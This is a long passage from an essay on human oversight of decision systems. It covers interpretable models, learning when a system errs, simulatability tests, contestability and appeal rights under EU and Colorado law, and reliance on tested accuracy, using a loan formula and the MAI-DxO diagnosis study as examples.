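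Newer evidence suggests that simple models are often only slightly less accurate than black boxes, but sometimes much less accurate. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes with logistic regression and decision trees on seven datasets, scoring accuracy from 0 to 1. The better simple method came within 0.05 of the best black box on five datasets but trailed it by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. The choice of simple method also mattered. On one dataset logistic regression scored 0.36 and a decision tree 0.93, so a lender that tried only logistic regression would badly overestimate the accuracy lost by using a simple model.

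Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Their results show what a lender gives up by choosing a shorter interpretable model over a longer one, but not by choosing an interpretable model over a black box, because they tested no black boxes. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input, were the most accurate overall, though their lead was slight for yes-or-no predictions. Billa and colleagues class them as decomposable rather than simulatable, so a person could not easily work through one. Trees optimised to be small were almost as accurate as ordinary decision trees and had far fewer branches, though they took about a hundred times as long to train. For yes-or-no predictions, the researchers could not tell from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best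 on it, so a lender has to build the simple models to find out how good they are.

A compromise is to let a simple model handle the cases it can and pass the others to a black box. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, trained such hybrids on fifteen datasets. Raising the minimum share of cases that the tree had to handle from a quarter to three quarters lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the training method. For the cases it handles, the tree, unlike LIME, guarantees that everyone who follows the same path through it gets the same result. The tree also determines which cases go to the black box, so an officer can see in advance which outputs he won't be able to predict. Unfortunately, these are the complicated cases, whose outputs he may most need to predict.

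The gap is probably wider for other kinds of data. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that black boxes may have a larger advantage when the data has very many inputs, complex relationships or subtle patterns. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and has worked on networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on, and their explanations reflect what they actually compute, but nobody could do the computation by hand.

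Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions the law should forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The recent results support at least the weaker rule, because the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies so much between datasets that nobody can know it without testing one.

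### Learning where a complex system fails

People also learn to predict systems whose inner workings they can't inspect. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies the mental models that people form of a system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. For a case *x*, the system recommends *h(x)*, and the error boundary is a function *f(x, h(x))* that is true when the recommendation is correct. The overseer's mental model is a function *m(x′)* that is true when he trusts the system, where *x′* contains the features he can see. He follows bad advice when *m* is true and *f* is false, and rejects good advice when *m* is false and *f* is true.

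The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which in the lending example is a score of 30. An officer with the formula knows exactly where the decision boundary lies but may not know which refusals are mistakes. A colleague with twenty years' experience may know that the formula undervalues seasonal workers without ever having seen it.

Bansal and colleagues suggested three properties that make a system's errors easier for an overseer to learn. The error boundary should be simple to describe, as in "it fails for young patients with low blood pressure". It should be consistent, so that the system nearly always fails for those patients and rarely for others. And each case should have few features, since every extra feature gives the overseer more possible patterns to consider.

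They tested this with a game in which people checked objects on an assembly line with advice from a system called Marvin. Players couldn't judge the objects themselves. They could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that found the true answer but paid nothing. Accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Marvin failed on a particular kind of object, and players had to discover which. One player learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and finally all small circles.

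Players did worse when Marvin failed on two kinds of object instead of one, and generally did worse when objects had more visible features. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects in the bad group and 15% of the others, the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to half throughout. Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate system if its errors are easier to learn.

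The players learned all this without any explanation of how Marvin worked, but they found out after every round whether they had been right. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, which probably made learning look easier than it was. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, so he will learn about bad approvals slowly. He will learn hardly anything about bad refusals, because he never finds out whether someone he refused would have repaid.

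Documentation can fill some of this gap. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how a system performs on particular groups of cases, which developers have to find out by testing anyway. An officer could also use what-if access to vary the details of a file and see how the system's recommendation changes, though this wouldn't show whether the recommendation is right.

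Someone who knows when a system fails can avoid the conditions that cause the failure, as well as override the system. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers planted failures in an AI. One version stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood such a condition could draw the enemies elsewhere and keep using the AI. These failures followed exact rules, but language models' failures often don't. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, describe such models as "jagged", meaning that they do some tasks better than any person and fail unexpectedly at others. They argue that the mental models people bring from older technology and human teamwork don't fit these systems.

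An overseer's knowledge of a system can also go out of date. Suppose the officer knows the ten cases in 100 that the system gets wrong, and always decides those correctly himself. Together they make no mistakes. An update then raises the system's accuracy from 90% to 93% by correcting eight of the old errors and introducing five new ones. The officer still decides the ten old cases himself, though the system now gets only two of them wrong, and he accepts the five new errors. The system is more accurate, but the two together now make 95 correct decisions instead of 100. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore recommends that developers keep updates compatible with what users expect. One measure of compatibility is the share of previously correct cases that stay correct, which here is 85 out of 90, or 94%.

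### Measuring whether someone can predict a system

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Doshi-Velez and Kim, defines forward simulation as a test of whether people can state a system's output. It also defines counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and has to say what change would produce a different output. For the applicant who scored 20, "€10,000 more income" would be a correct answer.

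Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the counterfactual test by showing people an altered input and asking them to predict the output, because this is easier to do on a large scale. (This is Mohit Bansal, not the Gagan Bansal of the Marvin game.) *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term in this newer sense. The applicant took such a test when she had to predict the decision for someone with €60,000 and four missed payments.

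These tests are easy to get wrong, and Hase and Bansal introduced several safeguards. A LIME explanation usually reveals the output, so they test people on different cases from the ones they explain. People first study examples without explanations and make predictions, then study the same examples with explanations and predict again, so that any improvement can be credited to the explanations. They also balance cases that the system gets right against cases it gets wrong. Otherwise an officer who is good at judging who will repay could predict an accurate system's output without knowing anything about it. Finally, people have to answer every question, whereas *Do Models Explain Themselves?* measures precision only on cases for which the explanation implies an answer. An explanation that covers very few cases can score well on that measure without helping the officer predict the system's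 output for most applicants.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit of an explanation with two formulas:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalized gain = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose an officer correctly predicts 70% of outputs without explanations and 79% with them. The explanations raise his accuracy by 9 of the 30 percentage points he could have gained, so the normalized gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. A value of 1 means perfect prediction with explanations, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means that the explanations made his predictions worse.

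The normalized figure becomes unstable when people already predict well. In a test with 100 cases, one more correct answer adds about 0.03 if the officer started at 70%, but 0.20 if he started at 95%. Both figures also measure how much the explanation helped rather than how well the officer predicts afterwards. At 79% he still mispredicts about one case in five, which may be too many for oversight however large the gain was.

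Results also depend on which altered cases the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues object to tests that change only one feature, since these can't show whether an explanation captures how features interact. But if a case differs too much from the original, the explanation may not contain enough information to predict the model's answer. For example, the explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea isn't enough to predict how the model would compare a pea with a dollar bill, because that also depends on its estimate of the bill's weight. Mayne and colleagues therefore use real cases that differ from the original in at most two features.

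### Reasonable time and predictable mistakes

Choosing a supposedly simple model doesn't guarantee that people can predict its behaviour. Lipton's warning about unwieldy linear models, rule lists and deep trees also applies to Rudin's preferred methods, and Lipton admits that the "reasonable" time in his definition of simulatability is subjective. Rudin cites research that people can handle about seven items at once. Billa and colleagues limit ordinary decision trees to six levels, which allows up to 64 end points, while Schwartz and colleagues allow ten levels, or up to 1,024 end points, though they penalise size. A doctor at a bedside also has less time than a loan officer with an afternoon for each file. A law that required simulatable models would have to specify who must be able to predict them and how quickly. A test with real users would still be better evidence of predictability than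 the model's size, since people in the apartment-price experiment predicted the model's output badly when it had only eight weights.

A long set of rules, like a large decision tree, can give short reasons for individual decisions. Rudin describes a model that refuses a loan if any of several hundred rules applies. The one rule that applied to an applicant fully explains her refusal, but a loan officer would have to remember every rule to predict the next decision.

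Borrowers can also exploit a system they can predict. In Lipton's example, they improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which raises their score without making them more able to repay. Rudin replies that a score people can game is probably badly designed, and that improving one's score should mean becoming more creditworthy. This is a good answer for missed payments, but it is harder to apply to debt ratios, which may be informative only until borrowers start to manipulate them.

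The most serious difficulty is that a system can be predictably wrong. Lipton describes a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. In the data they did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would lose the treatment that had protected them. A doctor who knew how the model treated asthma could predict this mistake and override it, because she also knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A clerk who had memorised the model but knew no medicine could predict its output just as well, but would send the patient home without recognising the mistake.

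## The case for recommendations that can be contested

The loan officer who had the lender's whole formula correctly predicted 20 points for the applicant with the namesake, but nothing he knew gave him a reason to object, and the bank refused someone it should have approved. On a third view of oversight, an officer oversees a system only if he can reject a recommendation for a good reason and have the rejection take effect. Explanations and predictions are useful on this view insofar as they give him such reasons.

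Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) argue in *Shaping Our Tools* that, for experts who use decision support, contestability has distinct advantages over transparency and explainability, two remedies often proposed for opaque systems. They want designs that get professionals to engage with a system while they use it, and governance that keeps them questioning it afterwards.

### The argument and its premises

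The argument has four premises:

1. An overseer is there so that a wrong recommendation doesn't automatically become a wrong decision.
2. He does this job only if his rejections depend on whether the recommendation is wrong.
3. For that he needs grounds for doubt, time to follow them up, authority to depart from the system, and a record to check its output against.
4. An overseer who lacks any of these will approve nearly everything the system recommends.

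If all four are true, an overseer who lacks grounds, time, authority or a record only approves recommendations, and the bank would make much the same decisions without him.

The first premise is about the purpose of oversight, so no experiment could refute it. The second follows from the first by simple arithmetic. Suppose a bank's system is right about 95 of every 100 applicants, and an officer who wants to look independent reverses ten of those 100 recommendations at random. On average he reverses 9.5 right ones and 0.5 wrong ones, which leaves the bank with 95 − 9.5 + 0.5 = 86 correct decisions. Freedom to disagree makes decisions worse unless the officer can tell which recommendations to disagree with.

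The officer can have two kinds of good reason to disagree. He might have evidence that the recommendation is wrong, such as a bank statement showing that the applicant made a payment the file lists as missed. Or he might learn that the company supplying the payment records often confuses people with the same name, which removes much of his reason for trusting the refusal but doesn't show that it is wrong. Philosophers call the bank statement a rebutting defeater and the news about the supplier an undercutting one. An officer who sees only the word "refuse" has neither. Lipton draws a comparison with a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper and gets only the name of a conference. Even if the advice is good, she can't combine what the adviser knows with what she knows.

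The third premise is partly true by definition, because an officer who isn't allowed to depart from the score can't reject it. How much time he needs is an empirical question. With 120 files and an eight-hour day, he has four minutes for each, which is enough to check the addition but probably not to phone the supplier of the payment records.

The fourth premise is entirely empirical, and several cases in the European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) support it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In England in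 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that overseers also need something the third premise doesn't list, an employer who doesn't penalise them for doing their job. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. According to the European Union paper, staff understood the system well enough to override it and, in theory, had the power to do so. But many processed notices without proper review because management set targets for the number of notices and cared less about their accuracy.

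These cases are weaker evidence than they look. The Polish advisers lacked time, training, guidance and sometimes permission together, so we can't tell from their experience whether lacking just one of these is enough to make oversight fail. A high rate of agreement also proves little by itself. Police officers in Durham, in the north of England, frequently followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, but careful reviewers would have done the same if the tool was usually right. A proper test of the fourth premise would compare how often overseers approve *wrong* recommendations with and without each condition. Even if the results matched the argument's prediction, they would show only that oversight fails without these conditions. Researchers would still need to test whether overseers who have them reject the recommendations they should.

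### When the overseer disagrees

Officers and borrowers need different things to object. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes "designing for contestability", which lets expert users explore a system and give it feedback so that they make better decisions, from "designing for contestation", which gives decision-subjects the means to appeal. A borrower needs enough information to challenge a decision meaningfully, an effective appeals process, or both. She may never need to use the software herself, and in some settings it would be inappropriate for her to do so.

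The officer starts contesting a recommendation by questioning the evidence behind it. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) cites Veluwenkamp and Buijsman's view that the officer needs access to the normative reasons for an output and the authority to act on them. The formula shows him that two missed payments took 30 points off an applicant's score, but he also has to know why the bank counts missed payments. If the bank treats a missed payment as a sign that someone manages debt badly, he can argue that a payment missed because the bank's own website was down shouldn't count.

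The officer also has to be willing to use his authority. The European Union paper notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. The officer has reason to fear this, because if he approves an applicant against the system's advice and she defaults, the mistake is his, whereas nobody will ever find out if he follows the advice and refuses a good borrower. A written note of his reasons gives him some protection, because his manager can then judge the decision by what the officer knew at the time.

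The bank can learn from such notes too. Suppose officers override 40 refusals in a month and 30 of the applicants are seasonal workers. Each override corrects one decision, but together they suggest that the formula undervalues seasonal work. The bank will notice this only if someone reviews the overrides together. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* discusses TREWS, a system that alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis. Each alert that clinicians dismissed left a trace of their disagreement with the system, but the dismissals had consequences for the institution only where someone measured and reviewed their patterns.

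The same paper argues that oversight therefore needs answerability as well as contestability. A challenge should go to a named party with authority over the disputed matter. That party should review the evidence, give the challenger a reply with reasons, and record the outcome even if it changes nothing. Some reviews should also start without a challenge, for instance after a software update or when performance drops for one group of patients. When the health-records company Epic replaced its sepsis model, hospitals had to validate the new model on their own patients and explain how to read records made under the old one, whether or not anyone had complained.

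The case for contestability is limited because a challenge can correct only an error that somebody suspects. The loan officer never suspected the namesake's payment.

### When the decision-subject objects

The applicant did have reason to suspect it. For her suspicion to do any good, she needs notice of the decision, its grounds, a chance to reply, a reviewer who is independent of the first decision, and a remedy if she is right. Diakopoulos divides an idealised challenge into six steps, which in her case would go as follows:

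1. **Harm discovery.** She learns of the refusal. The letter should mention the score, or she won't know that there is one to question.
2. **System explanation.** She asks for the reasons and learns that her file shows two missed payments.
3. **Challenge consideration.** She compares this with her own records, and with any audits or documentation she can find, and decides whether an objection is worth making.
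4. **Challenge argument.** She sends a bank statement showing that she missed only one payment, and asks the bank to change its decision.
5. **AI system argument.** The other side may now defend the output. With decision support, the bank would probably do this itself, perhaps by replying that its lending policy rules out applicants with two missed payments.
6. **Resolution.** Somebody decides who is right. If she wins, the bank corrects the file, gets a score of 35 and approves the loan.

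The scheme separates explanation from justification. An explanation describes the facts and process behind a decision, and a justification appeals to a norm, such as a law or a company policy, to argue that the decision is acceptable. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because her debt-to-income ratio is above its limit. The bank might justify the limit as part of a responsible lending policy that protects people from debts they can't afford. She could dispute the explanation by replying that the bank has her debts wrong, or dispute the justification by arguing that a fair-lending rule should override the policy.

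These challenges need different reviewers. A clerk with access to the payment records can settle whether the applicant missed one payment or two. Another borrower might admit to missing two payments but argue that the bank shouldn't count those she missed while in hospital. Only someone with authority over the lending policy can decide that. Diakopoulos argues that AI systems can't and shouldn't settle disputes about their own decisions.

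Diakopoulos cites research by Pi and colleagues on dozens of real disputes, many of them drawn out, in which organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, blamed their own staff, withheld information, closed off ways of complaining, or conceded a little to gain time. The six steps work only if the borrower can make the bank explain itself and somebody can make it accept the result. An explanation can't provide that power, though courts, legislatures and the press can in different ways.

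People who challenge decisions also rarely act alone. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that their ability to challenge a decision depended on their dealings with others, such as front-line officials and third parties who could help them. The regulation experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed also distinguished individual from collective challenges, and courts from other channels. Collective challenges are particularly useful for systematic errors that look like isolated mistakes to each person affected. For example, if the supplier of payment records matches people by name alone, each affected borrower sees one odd mistake in her file, while a consumer group with fifty such files would see the cause.

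### Broad and narrow accounts

Researchers disagree about how much of this the word "contestability" should cover. In an early account (2017), Hirsch and colleagues treat it as a principle for designing software. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) reports that they value it because it helps ensure that people who might be affected by an output can correct errors and record disagreement. On this account, a comment box and an editable field in the loan software would be a start. Mulligan and Kluttz treat contestability as a way of governing a system as well as a feature of its interface.

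Alfrink and colleagues give a much broader account, in which AI systems should be open to human intervention throughout their lives, including during design. Borrowers could then object to the bank's plan to score missed payments before the bank scored anyone. Huang and Grote quote Alfrink and colleagues' view that such openness protects people against decision-making that is fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate or unjust. Almada, whom *Conceptualising Contestability* also discusses, proposes involving a representative sample of the people affected in the design, partly so that fewer of them will need to contest decisions later.

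The narrow account from Huang and Grote covers only one person's challenge to one decision, but it allows different kinds of information and remedies. The information doesn't have to explain anything. For example, telling the applicant that the bank's model was very uncertain about her wouldn't explain the refusal, but it would strengthen her case. The information also doesn't have to concern the model's internal logic, because the error may lie elsewhere, as it does with the namesake. She can use the information to demand a review, a correction, a fresh run of the procedure or a reversal.

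Each account leaves out something that oversight needs. Under the narrow one, a bank could give the applicant excellent evidence but employ nobody with the authority to act on it. Under the broad one, a bank that consulted borrowers for a year about the design of the score might seem to have done a lot, even if it never reopened a refusal. But the broad account does cover cases where every decision follows the rules and the rules are bad. The experts in Schmude and colleagues' study said of a system that predicts welfare fraud in France that neither explanation nor contestation is effective if the policy behind a system is flawed. The narrow account is the better guide to whether a particular borrower can challenge a particular refusal, as long as one adds the procedure and authority that it assumes.

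Lipton's requirement that an explanation rest on falsifiable propositions is older than most of these accounts and easier to apply. "Your profile resembles those of customers who defaulted" does not meet it unless the bank discloses how the profiles are similar. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by Kerry Thornhill on draft rules in Colorado, gives a similar example about hiring. An applicant who hears that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she hears that her file shows four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, she can question the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

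Passing this test isn't enough, because an explanation can be falsifiable but irrelevant. If a language model cites a short employment history but actually recommended refusal because of missed payments, the applicant won't change the recommendation by proving that she has held her job for ten years. Lipton recognized this problem but left open how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and not merely appeasing.

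### Enough evidence to review, enough to overturn

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the applicant's evidence. It must meet the triggering standard to start a review and the overturn standard to reverse the decision. Showing a serious possibility of error is enough to start a review, but Huang and Grote leave the exact level of both standards to the law or practice in each field.

The reason for having two standards is easiest to see with some invented costs. Suppose that a review costs the bank €100 and settles whether the refusal was wrong, and that a wrong refusal does €2,000 of harm to the applicant. If *p* is the probability that the refusal was wrong, a review is worthwhile when

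p × €2,000 > €100

which means when *p* is above 5%. Now suppose the bank has to decide on the evidence it already has, and that approving someone who won't repay costs €8,000. It should overturn the refusal only when

p × €2,000 > (1 − p) × €8,000

which means when *p* is above 80%. A bank statement that raises the probability of error to 40% should therefore get the applicant a review but not yet a loan. If the supplier then confirms that the payment belongs to someone else, she should get the loan as well.

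With these figures, a bank that demanded proof before reviewing a complaint would be applying the 80% standard where the 5% standard belongs. It would turn away most of the people whom a review would help, because the bank or its suppliers often hold the decisive evidence. A low standard for triggering a review partly offsets this disadvantage to the person complaining. The figures also depend on the setting. If a wrong refusal means that someone stays in prison, even a very small chance of error justifies a review.

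### The law on contesting decisions and overseeing systems

European law treats the decision-subject and the overseer in separate statutes. Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, an organisation that makes certain automated decisions about a person must at least let them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Yurrita Semperena interprets this as calling for explanations, human intervention and a way to appeal. Article 22(3) doesn't mention explanation, but Huang and Grote note that some lawyers derive a right to explanation from the right to contest.

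In a crowdsourced study, Yurrita Semperena also tested how these elements affect people's sense of fairness. Explanations and appeals made people rate decision-making as fairer in how it informed and treated them. The study found no evidence that human oversight did the same, though a later study found that human intervention had a positive effect. These ratings measure perceived fairness, and people may feel fairly treated even when appeals almost never succeed.

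Like the GDPR's right to an explanation, the right to contest covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The bank can therefore avoid Article 22 by giving its officer real power to disagree, but it may be tempted to give him only the appearance of that power. The European Union paper, which doesn't offer legal interpretation, recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should by default treat the system as if it decided by itself and oversee it accordingly.

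Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the human overseer be able to disregard or reverse an output. It also provides for what *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* (Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica, 2026) describes as interface tools for real-time control, including a stop button. A stop button is less useful to a loan officer, who wants to reject one recommendation and keep the other 99, than it is on a machine that is about to injure someone. The power to override a single output is more important for decision support, but it is of little use to an overseer who has no grounds for using it. For stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring, these duties apply from 2 December 2027. Article 14 does not give the borrower a right to a review.

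Schmude and colleagues find rights to contest elsewhere in European law, including the right to be heard in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They observe that such texts give no guidance on turning these rights into requirements for a system. The organisations that use the systems, along with standards bodies and civil society groups, will therefore determine much of what the rights mean in practice.

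In the United States, Colorado is working out these details in rules under its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. In a comment filed on 24 October 2026 on an interim draft of 6 October, Thornhill asks for reasons specific to each decision, timely access to the supporting information, protection from avoidable harm during a review, reviewers who can change the outcome, and records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker considered. Thornhill also asks institutions to distinguish the factors behind a score from their own reasons for acting on it. This may be the most useful request for decision support, because a borrower who gets only the factors behind her 20 points can't tell whether the officer thought about them. These are proposals, and Contestability doesn't present them as existing law.

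### Cost, strategic challenges and double standards

Schmude and colleagues accept that courts couldn't handle a universal right to contest, and conclude that most challenges will have to go through other channels. Reviewing challenges within the French welfare agency would be a real expense, but a modest one next to the investigations it already carries out. The system covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. If one in ten of those 100,000 objected and each review took three hours, the agency would need 30,000 hours of work a year, or about 19 full-time staff.

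Giving every overseer more time costs more. If the loan officer spent 20 minutes on each file instead of four, the bank would need five times as many officers. It can avoid most of this expense by checking only certain files for certain errors. In the lender's formula, one wrongly recorded missed payment takes away 15 points, so correcting it can turn a refusal into an approval only if the score is at least 15 and below 30. The bank could verify payment records for those applicants alone, and would have caught the namesake's missed payment in the file that scored 20. Such checks depend on knowing how the system works, so the case for contestability relies partly on the case for simple models here.

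Some people will also challenge correct decisions in the hope that the reviewer makes a mistake. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often reviewers do so. Suppose that a loan is worth €2,000 to a borrower who knows the refusal was right, and that a challenge costs her €20 in time and postage. If reviewers wrongly overturn 3% of correct refusals, her expected gain is €60, which is more than the challenge costs. At 0.5%, it is only €10, so a challenge isn't worthwhile. Careful review can therefore discourage groundless challenges without a fee. A fee would also deter people with good grounds but little money. The triggering standard helps too, since a borrower has to produce something specific that the bank can check with a third party. Forged evidence remains a problem, as it is for loan applications themselves.

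The last objection is that contestability holds software to a standard that people don't meet. Lipton observes that human beings have none of the kinds of transparency that researchers ask of models, and a loan officer who refuses someone on a hunch may be unable to say where the hunch came from. This objection is weaker against contestability than against a demand for transparency, because people already appeal judges' decisions and get second opinions on doctors' advice without knowing how the judge's or doctor's brain works.

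*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that human decisions are easier to understand than the comparison suggests. We know a great deal about the social norms and habits that shape them, so we can often find the reason for a decision whether or not the decision-maker can state it. A borrower who suspects that a loan officer looks down on people from her neighbourhood knows what sort of evidence to look for. She has no comparable background knowledge about a model with forty composite variables.

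The objection succeeds against a version of the proposal that would legally require independent review only when software was involved. Many lenders have never offered such a review when an officer refuses a loan unaided, so a bank could escape the duty by going back to hunches, and its borrowers might end up with worse decisions and no appeal. The right to a review should cover both kinds of decision, because a borrower whose file contains somebody else's missed payment has the same complaint whether a formula or an officer deducted the points.

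## The case for relying on tested performance

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They had good grounds for using both drugs, because patients who took them did better. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) applies the same standard to software, arguing that a hospital should use a system that has proved more accurate than the alternatives, even if no one can explain its outputs.

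### Trusting what has worked

London argues that medicine often lacks a sound theory of why its treatments work, so a demand for explanations can favour a plausible explanation over good results. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1991) is a well-known example of this danger. Irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death after a heart attack, so doctors had a convincing explanation for giving survivors drugs that suppress them. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs in the trial died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

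London, quoted by Buijsman, warns that putting explainability before accuracy can harm "patients whose diseases go undiagnosed", as well as those who undergo unnecessary tests. If an opaque system finds 94 of every 100 tumours and an explainable one finds 90, a hospital that insists on the explainable one misses four more tumours in every 100. This argument does not apply where a simple model performs equally well.

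Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, call their version of the view computational reliabilism. They argue that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose that a system recommends if the process behind it usually gives trustworthy results. Buijsman points out that reliability here depends not only on test scores but also on how developers specified, coded and maintained the system, and on whether its outputs are a sensible basis for the decision. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs might do well on a test and still fail this standard, because experts don't believe that facial structure indicates criminality. So somebody has to understand what the system uses, though the doctor relying on it needn't.

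Krishnan (2020) argues that people can detect discrimination without explanations too. If a system misses 5% of tumours in men and 15% in women, comparing outcomes reveals the problem, and developers can reduce it without making the model explainable. But the comparison needs many cases, and Kenji, the rejected job applicant, can't use it to find out whether his race affected his result.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, add that the available explanations may give doctors false confidence. A heat map can highlight the part of a chest X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to a sign of disease there or to something irrelevant. A doctor will tend to assume that the model used the sign she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues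 accept that developers can use such methods to study a model's behaviour over many cases. For individual patients, they would rather rely on thorough validation.

Philosophers who oppose a right to explanation are mostly concerned with institutions. According to Huang and Grote, Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object that the right holds software to a higher standard than people, and argue that lawmakers should heavily revise or refuse it. Taylor also doubts that algorithmic explanations reliably identify what made the difference to a decision. The double-standard objection is weaker for credit than for most decisions, because US lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, whether a person or a formula made the decision.

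### MAI-DxO and simulated patients

The best recent evidence for relying on performance also comes from medicine. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors. It selects questions to ask about a patient and tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

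*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind an earlier version. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or system asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with access to the full file reveals only what they ask for. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

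*Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes these results from the *Science* paper:

| Cases | Number of cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 304 | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Emergency patients admitted to hospital | 325 | 80.3% | 46.8% |

On the difficult cases the doctors could consult reference materials. Doctors without them got 22% right.

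A gap this large is strong evidence that the system is better than a generalist at reaching a diagnosis from a file, but a hospital would need to know more before relying on it. None of the difficult cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system finds diseases that aren't there. The doctors were generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to specialists. When a doctor or the system ordered a test that the real patient never had, the model with access to the file made up a plausible result.

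The emergency cases look more like ordinary practice, but researchers selected them too. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that every case had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and that the researchers excluded patients admitted directly to intensive care. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, some answers marked wrong may have been right, and vice versa.

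If MAI-DxO were a drug, it would have done very well in laboratory tests. Regulators normally approve a drug based on whether patients who take it do better, which no simulation can measure. Microsoft plans a study in which real patients will use the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### What a weaker overseer's veto adds

If MAI-DxO performs as well in hospitals, the doctors overseeing it will often be worse at diagnosis than the system they can overrule. Suppose a system is right in a share *a* of cases. The overseer replaces a share *c* of its wrong answers with right ones, and a share *d* of its right answers with wrong ones. She improves the results only if

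c × (1 − a) > d × a

For a system that is right 83% of the time, *c* has to be about five times *d*. At 95% it has to be more than 19 times *d*, and at 99% more than 99 times.

In 100 diagnoses, the system gets 83 right and 17 wrong. If the doctor corrects six of the 17 errors, roughly the 36% rate at which the doctors in the study succeeded alone, she improves overall accuracy only if she changes fewer than six of the 83 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. She would probably correct fewer than six errors, because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for her too.

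This is a good argument against asking a doctor to second-guess every diagnosis, but a weaker one against a veto she uses only when she has a specific reason, such as evidence the model was not given. Some mistakes are also more harmful than others. A veto that blocks one fatal dose can be worthwhile even if it also delays many harmless ones and lowers the share of correct decisions.

The overseer also has to weigh the system's performance record properly, and people are bad at this. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019) that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Seeing the model's results helped only somewhat, since people who watched it get 55% of cases right ended up agreeing with it about 75% of the time. A hospital therefore can't just publish an accuracy figure and expect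 its doctors to defer to a good system and resist a poor one. Clinicians may also follow biased advice when they are shown it.

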